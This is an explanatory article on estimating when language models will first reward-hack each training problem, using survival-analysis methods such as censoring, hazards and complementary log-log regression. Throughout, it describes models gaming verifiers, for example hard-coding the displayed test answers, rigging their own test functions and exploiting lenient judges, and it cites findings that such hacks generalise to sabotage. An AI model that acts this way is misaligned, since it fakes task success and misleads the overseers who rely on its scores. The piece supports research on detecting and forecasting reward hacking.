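# Estimating which training problems will be reward-hacked, from the times of the first hacks

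## Reward hacking in training and why the time of the first hack matters

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system earns its reward through a flaw in the scoring, without doing the intended task. It arises in reinforcement learning, which developers use to train language models to write code and solve mathematics. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the program gives a wrong answer a high score, training makes that answer more likely too.

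A training run can include thousands of problems, and the model may start hacking them at different times. It may hack one problem in the first twenty steps, another after several hundred, and a third not at all before the run ends. Statisticians have long used survival analysis for this kind of data. It was developed to study events such as death and relapse in medicine, where patients differ in their risks and some are still well when the study closes. Here the event is the model's first hack of a problem, and the same methods can estimate how soon it is likely to happen from the problem's features and the hacks already seen on other problems.

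### How training comes to reward a wrong answer

The basic unit is the problem, which is one training prompt together with the check that scores answers to it. At each training step, the software draws a batch of problems, and the model (called the policy in the literature) writes a group of separate answers to each. Each answer is a rollout, and each time a problem appears in a batch is a visit. A verifier assigns each rollout a reward. It may be a test suite, an answer-matching rule or a second language model acting as judge. The verifier is part of an environment, which is the code, tests, files and permissions the model works within. Many problems may share one environment.

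Much of the experimental work on hacking uses an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each rollout against the others on the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the advantage, which sets how strongly the update pushes the model towards or away from that rollout. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives the advantage of each accepted rollout as $\sqrt{7(1-q)/(8q)}$ in a group of eight with pass/fail rewards, where $q$ is the share of the group that the verifier accepts. An accepted rollout therefore gets about 2.5 if it is the only one, about 0.9 if four are accepted, and about 0.35 if seven are. If the verifier accepts all eight or none, the advantage is zero. The advantage doesn't depend on whether an accepted answer is right, so a hack that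 is the only accepted rollout on a hard problem gets the largest possible push.

Hard-coding the visible test cases is the simplest example of reward hacking. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on LeetCode programming exercises. In one set-up, the prompt displayed a few example inputs with their outputs, and the verifier gave half a point for code that compiled and three more for code that passed either the full hidden test suite or the displayed examples alone. One exercise asked for the number of ways to colour a grid, which requires an algorithm that works for any grid. One rollout returned 3 for a one-by-one grid, 6 for a one-by-two grid, 580986 for a five-by-five grid, and 0 for everything else. The three non-zero values were the answers to the displayed examples, so the program received the same 3.5 points as a correct one. If the other seven rollouts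 in a group of eight had compiled but failed the tests, GRPO would have given this one the full advantage of 2.5.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward hack as a rollout with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, where the proxy reward is the verifier's score and the true reward is whether the model did the task. The true reward is easy to compute for the paper's arithmetic puzzles. In most real training it is hard to obtain or unavailable, so a rising reward curve can hide a collapse in the skill it was meant to track. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the verifier's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4% over a GRPO run of only 320 sampled responses, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. More than half of the model's answers were already hacks when that run began, so the figures are evidence of how fast training amplifies a hack, but not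 much evidence of how long a model takes to find one.

### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

The obvious way to study which problems get hacked is to label every problem "hacked" or "not hacked" after the run ends, then look for features that separate the two groups. Four invented problems in a run of 400 steps can serve as an example.

| Problem | What happened | Yes/no label | Record with time |
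|---|---|---|---|
| A | First hack at step 20 | Hacked | Event at step 20 |
| B | First hack at step 390 | Hacked | Event at step 390 |
| C | No hack in the whole run | Not hacked | No event through step 400 |
| D | No hack, but engineers withdrew it at step 60 | Not hacked | No event through step 60 |

Problems A and B have the same label, although a repair at step 100 would have been in time for B and far too late for A. B's label also depends on when the run ended. If the run had stopped at step 380, B would have been labeled safe, even though the problem itself was the same. C and D also share a label, although C's 400 steps without a hack are some evidence that it is sound, and D's 60 steps are much weaker evidence. A classifier trained on these labels would learn to treat problems like D as safe.

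This happens with real data. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes runs in which a small Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received hidden reward for using one planted word. For "forgotten", half of the responses contained the word by step 11. "Midnight" took 18 steps, "ocean" 44 and "copper" 45. "Tuesday", which the untrained model almost never used in such a story, stood at 47.7% and was still climbing when training stopped at step 100. A yes/no label at the half-way mark would file "Tuesday" with words that the model never picked up at all. (These are run-level onsets, the steps at which hacking passes a chosen share of all rollouts in a run. A first-hack time belongs to a single problem and will usually come earlier. The loss of information is the same for both.)

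Survival analysis keeps the time and the label together, and it needs three ideas to do so.

Censoring is incomplete knowledge of when the event happened. "Tuesday" is censored at step 100 and problem D at step 60, so the record should show only that the event had not occurred by those steps. Nobody knows when it would have occurred. Recording "never" overstates what is known, and so does recording the last step of the run as the time of the event.

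The hazard at a given visit is the probability that the model hacks a problem at that visit, given that it has not hacked the problem before. The survival probability is the chance that the problem is still unhacked after that visit. To survive three visits, a problem must go unhacked at each one, so its survival probability is the product of one minus the hazard at each visit.

Researchers already apply these terms to language models outside training. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026), agents can eat a marshmallow immediately or wait for a larger reward. The event is the first minute in which an agent eats, and the hazard is the chance that it eats in a given minute if it has waited until then. An agent that waits until the end is censored.

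Counting hacked problems can underestimate the chance of a hack when some problems are withdrawn early. Suppose that 100 problems receive a first visit and the model hacks 5 of them, a hazard of 5%. Engineers then withdraw 45 of the remaining 95 for unrelated reasons. The other 50 receive a second visit and the model hacks 5 of those, a hazard of 10%. The survival probability after two visits is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, so the chance of a hack within two visits is 14.5%. Dividing the 10 hacked problems by the original 100 gives only 10%, because it treats the 45 withdrawn problems as if they had received a second visit and not been hacked. The 14.5% estimate assumes that the withdrawn problems were as hackable as those that stayed. If engineers had withdrawn them because they looked suspicious, 14.5% would be too low as well.

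### Which problem next, and which repair first

An engineer in the middle of a run has usually seen some hacks already. They need to know which of the remaining problems the model will hack next, and which environments are worth the hours it takes to read rollouts, rewrite tests and close off files. This means estimating each problem's hazard, which is the chance that a problem unhacked so far will be hacked in the next stretch of training. Engineers also have little time for these repairs. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes merged across 114 environment repositories during one run, even though the environments had been audited before it started.

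It helps to ask separately whether a loophole exists, when this policy will find it, and how much finding it will matter.

A person can often find out whether an environment has a loophole without training a model, by reading the code or giving the verifier bad answers. But a model can go through a whole training run without exploiting a loophole within its reach. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, with a flawed verifier for each type and hints in the problem descriptions that made the exploit possible to work out. Reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models produced hacking very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told the model to look for hacks. Khalifa and colleagues gave eight off-the-shelf models the same loophole, and only two learned to exploit it when training began directly with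 reinforcement learning. They then fine-tuned the other models on worked solutions, about 1.2% of which happened to be hacks, and trained them again. One of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up hacking about 96% of the time. The environment was the same in both experiments, so the increase came from a change in how readily the model produced the hack.

The time of discovery depends on both the policy and the verifier, so auditing the verifier alone will rank the dangers badly. Lyu and colleagues trained a model against language-model judges that accept various kinds of junk answer as correct. The policy came to exploit one of these flaws in 12 of their main runs, and in 6 of those 12, the first flaw it exploited was not the one the judge accepted most often. The time also depends on chance, because a model has to sample a hack before training can reinforce it. Deng and colleagues found that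 repeated runs with identical settings became dominated by hacking at different steps. A sensible forecast therefore gives a probability for each stretch of training, since a single date would be too precise.

A first hack matters more if training carries the habit to other problems, as it may, and models seem to differ in this. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on one set of exploits, then tested them on exploit types they had not seen, without asking them to cheat. GPT-OSS 20B exploited about a quarter of the cases and Qwen 3 32B fewer than 5%. The result is only suggestive because the models were trained by fine-tuning and not reinforcement learning, but it gives some reason to worry more about a first hack by GPT-OSS 20B than by Qwen 3 32B. The harm can also go beyond the scores. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that hacks learned in production coding environments generalised to broader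 misalignment, including sabotage, and *Avalon-M1* cites their study as a reason for its audits.

First-hack times are direct evidence on the second of these questions. They cannot show that an environment is sound, because a problem may have an exploit that the model hasn't found yet. They also don't measure how much damage a hack does. A problem that the model will probably hack next week may deserve more attention than one it will probably hack tomorrow, if several hundred other problems have the same flaw as the one hacked later.

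### The nearest published work

No published study appears to fit a hazard model to the times at which individual problems are first hacked during training. Lyu and colleagues came closest. They fitted a Cox model, the standard regression for hazards, to the step at which a policy began to exploit each of 14 families of junk answers. Because their unit is a family of answers within a run, the model estimates which families will be exploited and how soon, but not which training problems will be hacked first.

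Other work has one half of the combination. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) charts when a model first hacks over ten games of Wordle, with memory carried over between games, but the model's weights don't change as it plays. SimHack, a simulator by Deng and colleagues, forecasts when hacking begins in a training run as a whole. To fit and test it, they logged whether each rollout was correct, a hack or other, for every prompt and training step, across 325 runs and more than 19 million rollouts. They plan to release the data. If the labels are reliable, such a log could give the time of the first hack on each problem in each run.

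## Defining and recording the first hack on each problem

An engineer has to extract first-hack times from a log of rollouts, rewards and labels, and two engineers can get different times from the same log. For example, they may differ on whether one suspicious rollout is enough to count as the first hack, or on whether to measure time in training steps or visits to the problem. Several of these choices have no single right answer, but the engineer should make them before fitting a model, because they change what the hazard means.

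### What counts as the event

The simplest event to record is the first visit at which at least one rollout is a confirmed hack. It is a good default because training can begin to reinforce a hack after a single success. But the recorded time then depends on a single label and on which rollouts happened to be sampled.

A stricter event is the first visit with two confirmed hacks. It comes later, and it ignores problems where the model found a hack once and never repeated it. An engineer could also wait until hacks make up some share of the group. With 16 rollouts, each rollout is 6.25% of the group, so any threshold up to 6.25% means the same as "at least one", and a threshold of half means eight hacks. By then, training has probably been rewarding the behaviour for a while, so the threshold measures how common the hack has become on that problem rather than when the model first found it.

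Studies that date the start of hacking usually give one date for the whole run. Deng and colleagues put the onset at the first step where at least half of all rollouts are hacks. Their default batch has 16 problems with 16 rollouts each, so the threshold is 128 hacks out of 256. The model could reach it by hacking every rollout on only eight problems or half the rollouts on all 16, and the onset would be the same step. A 2% threshold would put the onset much closer to when the model discovers a hack, since six hacks would pass it, but all six could come from one problem, and the onset wouldn't show which.

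Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dated the onset of hacking more carefully. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and healthcare prompts with a language model as judge, and added half a point to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They tracked the average gap between the reward with and without this bonus, and the share of top-scoring answers that had the feature. They smoothed both measures over five steps and dated the onset to the first step at which both had reached their thresholds. No threshold is obviously correct, so they tried twelve pairs, combining a gap of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 with a share of 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%. They took the most common result as the onset and also reported the earliest and latest steps.

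For a bias towards certain words in the healthcare answers, the onset fell between steps 91 and 95 for all twelve pairs. For a bias towards a three-part format in the instruction-following answers, it ranged from step 301 to step 443, because the model adopted the format gradually. Quoting step 301 alone would wrongly imply that this bias had a precise onset.

Five authors also labeled 120 answers from before, around and after the onset in four runs, without knowing which step each answer came from. They rated each shortcut as absent, emerging or dominant. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.897, and the ratings differed by only one level in 34 of the 35 cases where they weren't unanimous. People can evidently recognize these shortcuts consistently. The audit is weaker support for the onset dates, because it tested whether the annotators agreed with each other,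 and all five had worked on the paper.

The same kind of sweep could be run on a record of individual problems. If the riskiest problems stay the same whether the event is defined as one hack, two hacks in a visit, or hacks in a quarter of the group, the choice of definition matters little. The sweep needs the number of confirmed hacks at every visit, so the log should keep these counts even after the first hack. The five-step smoothing is harder to reuse. Each smoothed value includes the two steps after it, so it can date an onset once the run is over but can't be used in a forecast made during the run.

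### Telling a hack from an honest failure

The cleanest way to label rollouts is to run a secure verifier alongside the flawed one. Training uses the flawed verifier's reward, and the engineer labels a rollout as a hack if the flawed verifier accepts it and the secure one rejects it.

EleutherAI built its coding problems this way and found that the comparison also flagged programs that weren't hacks. In the reinforcement-learning run it describes, many of the apparent hacks were genuine but buggy attempts that passed because the flawed verifier had too few tests. In its fine-tuning experiments, the smallest model, Qwen 3 4B, had a high success rate on the exploit type called inadequate test coverage because its genuine attempts tended to miss edge cases.

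These programs count as hacks under Khalifa and colleagues' definition, which compares only the two rewards, but for forecasting it's better to treat them as a different event. A model can write buggy code from the first step of training, whereas it has to discover a hack, which may then spread. If the engineer mixed the two, many problems would get a first-hack time of visit 1 only because they are hard and their tests are thin. A confirmed hack should therefore mean that the rollout exploited the flaw, for example by hard-coding the displayed answers or rewriting the tests. The engineer can record accidental passes in a separate column, since they are still a sign that the tests need work.

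Drawing this line takes judgement. In the exercises with visible examples, Deng and colleagues label a program as a hack only if it passes every example in the prompt and none of the hidden tests beyond them. They label a nearly correct algorithm that misses edge cases "other". This rule avoids counting accidental passes as hacks, but it can also miss real shortcuts. One shortcut printed in their paper is for an exercise that asks for the fewest copy and paste operations needed to produce n copies of a letter. The program returns n for every n above 1, which is correct whenever n is prime. If the hidden tests include a prime that isn't among the examples, the program passes that test and so doesn't count as a hack under this rule.

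Their rule for a second loophole is broader. This loophole lets the model write the function that tests its own solution, and they count a rigged test function as a hack even if the solution is correct. That makes sense for studying the model's tendency to cheat. But a correct solution does the intended task, so someone who wants the times of reward hacks in the strict sense would have to exclude rollouts with correct solutions.

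Hidden tests alone do not reliably identify hacks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems with tests they could read and edit, and held back up to ten more tests per problem. The reported percentages imply that, on the 145 problems with sound tests, about nine submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Only two of these were hacks; three were heuristics that worked for some inputs, and four were legitimate attempts. Each legitimate attempt failed just one hidden test, so a rule requiring several failures would not have labelled any of them a hack.

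The other nine problems had tests that contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several valid answers. The agents hard-coded answers far more often on these problems, and it was often debatable whether a submission was a hack. A secure verifier needs its own audit, because faults like these would make it flag honest solutions as hacks.

### How small label errors add up

Label errors do more damage to a first-event time than to an average. Suppose that a labeler wrongly flags 1% of clean rollouts, with each error independent of the others. The hack rate for the whole run will be too high by at most one percentage point, which hardly matters. But the first-hack time depends on the earliest flag, and every clean rollout is another chance of a false one. If $f$ is the false-positive rate and $n$ the number of clean rollouts, the chance of at least one false flag is

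$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

A problem visited five times, with 16 rollouts per visit, has 80 chances to be wrongly flagged as hacked. At a 1% error rate per rollout, the probability of at least one false flag is $1-0.99^{80}$, or about 55%, so more than half of the problems that the model never hacked would be recorded as hacked.

The errors also make differences in risk between problems look smaller. On every problem, a visit of 16 clean rollouts has about a 15% chance of a false flag. If two problems had true hazards of 5% and 20%, their recorded hazards would be about 19% and 32%, so a fourfold difference in risk would look like less than a twofold one.

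An error rate of 1% is optimistic for an automatic judge. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) had six language models rate about 5,000 transcripts for reward hacking from 0 to 100. With the cut-off at 50, the best model flagged 2.2% of clean transcripts and the worst flagged 35.3%. At 2.2%, the chance of a false first hack within 80 rollouts is 83%. The benchmark combines transcripts from several public datasets, so the rate in a particular training run could be lower or higher. An engineer could lower it by raising the cut-off, but the judge would then miss more hacks.

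Two simple changes make a false first hack less likely. The first is to label only the accepted rollouts, since a rollout that earned no reward can't be a reward hack. If the verifier accepts a quarter of the 80 rollouts, this lowers the chance of a false first hack at a 1% error rate from 55% to 18%. The second is to require two flags in the same visit, which lowers the chance to about 5% even when all 80 rollouts are labeled. The 5% figure depends heavily on the errors being independent, which is doubtful within a single problem. A model may write the same odd but legitimate program several times in a group, and a judge that misreads it once will probably misread it again.

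A person should read the rollouts behind each apparent first hack. They can stop at the first confirmed hack on each problem, which limits the work. Gabor and colleagues had a human review every submission that a judge or another automatic check had flagged, and they had 27 problems to review.

Missed hacks are usually less serious. When a labeler misses the first hack, the recorded time becomes that of the next hack the labeler catches, which may be only one visit later if training is amplifying the hack. The delay could be long for a hack that stays rare, and it may also be longer for problems where the model uses tools over many turns. The four strongest judges that Quan and colleagues could compare across all their sources had detection rates 25 to 28 percentage points lower on the two datasets of this kind.

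### Steps, visits and rollouts

The model attempts only some of the problems at each training step, so steps are an imperfect measure of when a problem is first hacked, even though every log records them. The larger of the two problem sets that Deng and colleagues used has 992 problems. With 16 problems in each batch, one pass through the set takes 62 steps. Their runs on this set averaged about 220 steps, which at those settings is enough to reach each problem only three or four times.

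Suppose all 16 rollouts on a problem are clean at step 30, and three are hacks when training next samples the problem, at step 92. The policy became likely to hack the problem at some point during the 62 updates in between, but with no samples from that period, the record shows only that the change came after step 30 and no later than step 92. This is called interval censoring. Recording 92 as the exact step could overstate how long the policy remained unlikely to hack the problem.

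Counting in visits avoids this, as long as the event is the first hack to earn reward. The model can't earn reward on a problem it isn't attempting, so the event must have happened at the second visit, not between visits. Interval censoring comes back if the labels have gaps. Some of the simpler monitors that Wang and colleagues tested read only 16 evenly spaced steps from each run. If a labeler skipped steps like this and found a problem clean at visit 2 and hacked at visit 5, the first hack could have come at visit 3, 4 or 5.

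The visit clock is also incomplete, because it leaves out training on other problems. In the first pass through 992 problems, the model attempts some at step 1 and others at step 62. Each of these is a first visit, but by step 62 the policy has had 61 updates and may have learned to hack from other problems. The record therefore needs to include the training step as well.

It also needs the number of rollouts. If each rollout has a probability $p$ of being a hack, and the rollouts are independent, then a visit with $m$ rollouts has a hazard of

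$$h = 1-(1-p)^m.$$

With $p$ at 0.5%, the hazard is about 8% for a group of 16 and about 27% for a group of 64. The larger group gives the model more chances to find the hack, even though the problem and policy are the same. An engineer who pools runs with different group sizes without recording the group size could mistake a larger sample for a more hackable problem. Rollouts are a poor unit of time because all the rollouts in a visit come from the same policy and their order is meaningless. It is most practical to count time in visits and keep the step and group size as columns.

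### When problems enter and leave the record

A problem enters the record when training first reaches it, and the model may already be able to hack it by then. Deng and colleagues sampled each problem 256 or 1,024 times before training, depending on the loophole, to estimate how often the untrained model hacked it. A hack found this way earned no reward and changed no weights, so it makes more sense to record it as a feature of the problem than as its first-hack time. Excluding these problems as "already hacked" would remove some of the most dangerous ones and make the record depend on how many samples the engineer took. A hack with a one-in-a-thousand chance per rollout has a 64% chance of appearing in 1,024 samples and less than a 2% chance of appearing in 16.

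If engineers switch on the hack detector at step 100 and find a hack at a problem's next visit, the first hack may have come at that visit or at an earlier one that nobody checked. Its time is left-censored, meaning that only its latest possible value is known. If engineers instead add a problem to the pool at step 100, the problem has delayed entry. It shouldn't count among the problems that survived the earlier steps, since the model had no chance to hack it then.

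For most problems, the record will probably stop because the run ends before a hack, which statisticians call administrative right-censoring. Studies of run-level onsets face this too. Two of the eight set-ups that Wang and colleagues trained showed no hacking by the end, and they suggest that the model may have needed many more steps. Deng and colleagues assign runs that never reach their threshold an onset at the last step. For one of their test recipes, which had a lower learning rate than the others, both their simulator and a baseline of repeated real runs have an error of exactly zero, probably because nearly all the runs, real and simulated, ended without reaching the threshold. If so, the zero is good evidence that the simulator can identify a slow recipe, but it doesn't show that the simulator can predict when an onset will occur.

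Engineers may also withdraw a problem partway through, which is ordinary right-censoring unless they did it to repair a suspected flaw.

A model that solves a problem honestly at one visit can still hack it at the next, because the problem usually stays in the pool. If the engineers retire problems once the model has solved them, retirement prevents a first hack for the rest of the run, which makes it what statisticians call a competing event. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) treat correct and incorrect answers as competing events, because a response that finishes with a correct answer can no longer finish with a wrong one. When they asked Qwen3-8B for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, one response reached the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens, and another reached a wrong answer after 3,032. A third was still unfinished at the limit of 4,096 tokens,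 so they recorded it as censored.

Competing events change the forecast considerably. Let $h_H(t)$ be the probability that the model first hacks a problem at visit $t$, and $h_R(t)$ the probability that engineers retire it then, given that neither has happened before. Assume that only one of the two can happen at a visit. The chance of a hack by visit $t$ is

$$F_H(t)=\sum_{s=1}^{t} S(s-1)\,h_H(s), \qquad S(s)=\prod_{u=1}^{s}\bigl(1-h_H(u)-h_R(u)\bigr),$$

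where $S(s)$ is the chance that the problem is still unhacked and in the pool after visit $s$, and $S(0)=1$. Suppose that at every visit the hazard of a hack is 5% and the hazard of retirement is 20%. The formula gives a 15% chance of a hack within five visits. If the engineer treated retirement as ordinary censoring and used only the 5%, the answer would be $1-0.95^5$, or 23%. That would be the risk if nobody retired any problems and the hazard of a hack stayed at 5%. An engineer who wants to know how many hacks to expect in the run as planned should use 15%.

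### Problems that share a verifier

Treating each problem as a separate observation can make the evidence look stronger than it is. In later work, EleutherAI generated 1,200 coding problems, again with 26 flawed verifiers, or about 46 problems per verifier. Once the model has learned to fool a verifier on one problem, it may well be able to fool it on the others, so their first hacks could come close together. Forty-six early hacks might then be evidence of one bad verifier, but only weak evidence about the features of the 46 problems.

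Survey statisticians have a rule of thumb for how much information is lost when observations in the same group are correlated, as they may be for problems that share a verifier. With $m$ observations per group and a correlation of $\rho$ between observations in the same group, the effective sample size is the actual one divided by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 46 problems per verifier and a correlation of only 0.2, the divisor is 10, so 1,200 problems carry about as much information as 120 independent ones. The formula is for averages, so it gives only a rough idea of the loss for first-hack times.

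It's better to keep one record per problem than one per verifier, with columns for the environment and the verifier so that the analysis can allow for the grouping. Using one record per verifier would avoid the double counting, but it would lose the differences between problems. For example, a hint in one prompt may make a flaw much easier to find than it would be from another prompt. The run should have a column too, because if an engineer trains five times on the same pool, each problem has five first-hack times, and they aren't five independent problems.

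### Ten problems in one table

A small invented dataset illustrates the finished record. It has ten problems, A to J, with up to five visits each and 16 rollouts per visit. The event is the first visit with at least one confirmed hack. Engineers withdrew J after its second visit, and the run ended after the fifth visit. Only the prompts for A, B, C, E and J display the tests.

In the table below, 1 marks the visit when the first hack occurred, 0 marks a visit without a hack, and a dash means the problem was no longer at risk of a first hack.

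| Problem | Tests visible | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 | Visit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| B | Yes | 0 | 1 | – | – | – |
| C | Yes | 0 | 1 | – | – | – |
| D | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| E | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| F | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| J | Yes | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
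| **At risk** | | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| **First hacks** | | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A dash, unlike a zero, means that the problem is no longer in the group at risk. The model may keep hacking problem A at every later visit, but only the first hack counts, so A leaves the group after visit 1. Problem J leaves after visit 2 because its record is censored there. The model also hacked two problems for the first time at visit 2, so the number at risk falls from nine to six between visits 2 and 3.

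For analysis, each 0 or 1 gets its own row. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same layout for agents that choose at each step whether to claim or defer, with one row per step until the agent first claims or its record ends. Here are the rows for A, B, D and J.

| Problem | Visit | Tests visible | Rollouts | First hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Yes | 16 | 1 |
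| B | 1 | Yes | 16 | 0 |
| B | 2 | Yes | 16 | 1 |
| D | 1 | No | 16 | 0 |
| D | 2 | No | 16 | 0 |
| D | 3 | No | 16 | 1 |
| J | 1 | Yes | 16 | 0 |
| J | 2 | Yes | 16 | 0 |

The full table has 34 rows and 5 events. Twenty of the rows are for F, G, H and I, which had no events. A real table would also have columns for the run, the training step, the environment, the verifier, and the numbers of accepted rollouts, confirmed hacks and accidental passes.

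The four survivors are also the problems where label errors would do the most harm. If the model never hacked them but the labeler wrongly flagged 1% of their rollouts, this table would probably show about two of the four as hacked.

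## Fitting a hazard model to first-hack times

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is the usual first summary of censored data, and it needs no assumption about how the hazard changes from visit to visit. At each visit, the engineer calculates the hazard by dividing the number of first hacks by the number of problems still at risk, then multiplies the survival probability so far by one minus that hazard. Here is the result for the ten invented problems, A to J.

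| Visit | At risk | First hacks | Hazard | Survival after the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1/10 = 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 2/9 = 0.22 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0/4 = 0 | 0.47 |

The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the probability that a problem survives all five visits is 0.47. Engineers withdrew J after its second visit, so the estimate uses J for only those two visits. In effect, it then shares J's tenth of the sample equally among the six problems that reached visit 3, so each of them counts for 0.117 and the four survivors together for 0.47. Counting all five of the ten problems with no recorded hack as survivors would give 0.50, but that treats J as having survived all five visits. Leaving J out gives four in nine, or 0.44, but discards its two clean visits.

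With only ten problems, the estimate has a wide margin of error. Greenwood's formula, the standard one for this estimate, gives a 95% interval from about 0.15 to 0.74 when applied on the log-log scale.

A regression can handle a dozen features at once and adjust for runs that used different numbers of rollouts. An engineer could instead draw separate curves for groups of problems, such as those with visible tests and those with hidden ones, but the curves can't make that adjustment, and splitting the problems by a dozen features would soon make the groups too small.

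### From rollouts to a regression

The formula for a visit's hazard suggests a form for the regression. With $G$ independent rollouts that each have a probability $p$ of being a hack, the chance that all are clean is $(1-p)^G$, so

$$h=1-(1-p)^G.$$

With $p=0.001$, the hazard is 1.6% for a group of 16 and 6.2% for a group of 64. Four times as many rollouts give slightly less than four times the hazard, because a visit with two hacks still counts as one event.

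Moving the 1 across and taking logarithms twice separates the group size from the probability:

$$\log\bigl(-\log(1-h)\bigr)=\log G+\log\bigl(-\log(1-p)\bigr).$$

The left-hand side is the complementary log-log of the hazard. On the right, $-\log(1-p)$ is the hacking rate per rollout, which is almost the same as $p$ when hacks are rare (0.0010005 for a $p$ of 0.001). The regression lets this rate depend on the problem's features and on how far training has gone:

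$$\log\bigl(-\log(1-h_{it})\bigr)=\log G_{it}+\alpha(s_{it})+\beta^\top x_i.$$

Here $i$ is the problem, $t$ is the visit, $s_{it}$ is the training step of that visit and $x_i$ is the list of features. The baseline $\alpha$ is the log of the hacking rate on a reference problem at that step. Each coefficient in $\beta$ is the log of the factor by which a feature multiplies the rate. The term $\log G$ is an offset, which means it has no coefficient to estimate. It lets an engineer pool runs with different group sizes, or use a run with 16 rollouts per visit to forecast one with 64.

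Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, make the same assumption for a language model with fixed weights. They count the responses to a prompt up to the first unsafe one. If the responses are independent, this count follows a geometric distribution, as it does for any repeated draws with a constant $p$. They list cases where independence fails, such as tools whose behaviour changes over time. The rollouts in a GRPO group share one prompt and one set of weights, so independence is reasonable within a visit unless they also share files or tool state.

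Between visits, $p$ changes because training changes the policy. Deng and colleagues argue for treating hacking as evolving during training, since a policy that rarely hacks at first may discover an exploit and amplify it quickly. The baseline should therefore depend on the training step, even though each row of data is a visit. A smooth curve, or a separate baseline for each of a few long stretches of training, is usually enough. A separate baseline for every step would need far more hacks than most runs contain. Jiang and colleagues compromised in their model of when responses finish by letting the time trend bend at 18 points but penalizing every bend, so the trend stayed straight unless the data supported a change.

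An engineer with runs of different group sizes can also test the offset by estimating a coefficient for $\log G$ instead of fixing it at 1. A value well below 1 suggests that hacks cluster within a group, or that problems differ in ways the features don't capture.

### What the likelihood contains

To fit the model, software looks for the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the recorded data most probable. Let $y_{it}$ be 1 if the first hack on problem $i$ came at visit $t$ and 0 if the visit was clean, and let $V_i$ be the last visit at which the problem was at risk. The likelihood is

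$$L=\prod_i\prod_{t=1}^{V_i}h_{it}^{\,y_{it}}\,(1-h_{it})^{1-y_{it}}.$$

A clean visit contributes a factor of $1-h_{it}$, the chance of no hack at that visit, and the visit with the first hack contributes $h_{it}$. Problem B, which the model first hacked at its second visit, contributes $(1-h_{B1})\,h_{B2}$. Problem J contributes $(1-h_{J1})(1-h_{J2})$, with no factor for the three visits that didn't take place.

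This is also the likelihood of an ordinary yes/no regression on the 34 rows of the table, so any statistics package with a complementary log-log link can fit it. Suresh, Severn and Ghosh point out in *Survival prediction models* (2022) that any classifier that predicts probabilities can replace the regression. Using one row per visit keeps the table manageable. Deng and colleagues' 992 problems, with three or four visits each, would make about 3,500 rows, while a row for every problem at each of 220 steps would make more than 200,000.

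Using several rows from one problem isn't double counting, because each row's probability is conditional on the problem having survived its earlier visits. *Continuous and discrete-time survival prediction with neural networks* gives the underlying identity: the probability of an event at a given time is the hazard at that time multiplied by the probability of surviving until then. Multiplying the probabilities of B's rows therefore gives the probability of B's whole record. Multiplying across problems also assumes that the problems are independent, which may not hold for two problems with the same verifier.

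The likelihood also assumes that, among problems with the same features, the reason a record stopped is unrelated to when the hack would have come. Davidov and colleagues protect this assumption by fixing the number of responses per prompt before sampling. If they adjusted the number based on the responses, their guarantee would no longer apply to their data. Engineers who withdraw a problem because its rollouts look suspicious break the assumption in the same way.

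### One feature and five hacks

The smallest useful model has a constant baseline and one feature, whether the prompt displays the tests. The five problems with visible tests had 4 first hacks in 11 visits, and the five with hidden tests had 1 in 23. In a model this simple, the fitted hazards are just these fractions, 36% and 4.3%. With 16 rollouts in every visit, the probabilities per rollout are

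$$1-(1-4/11)^{1/16}\approx 2.8\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-(1-1/23)^{1/16}\approx 0.28\%.$$

The rate is about ten times higher with visible tests, so $\beta$ is about 2.3. In groups of 64, the same rates would give a hazard per visit of 84% with visible tests and 16% without them.

The tenfold difference is very uncertain because it is based on five hacks. The usual approximate 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.1 to 91, and changing a single label can change the estimate substantially. If the hack on D was a false alarm and D was clean for all five visits, the problems with hidden tests had no hacks and the ratio is infinite. If the model had also hacked F at its fifth visit, the ratio would be about 5.

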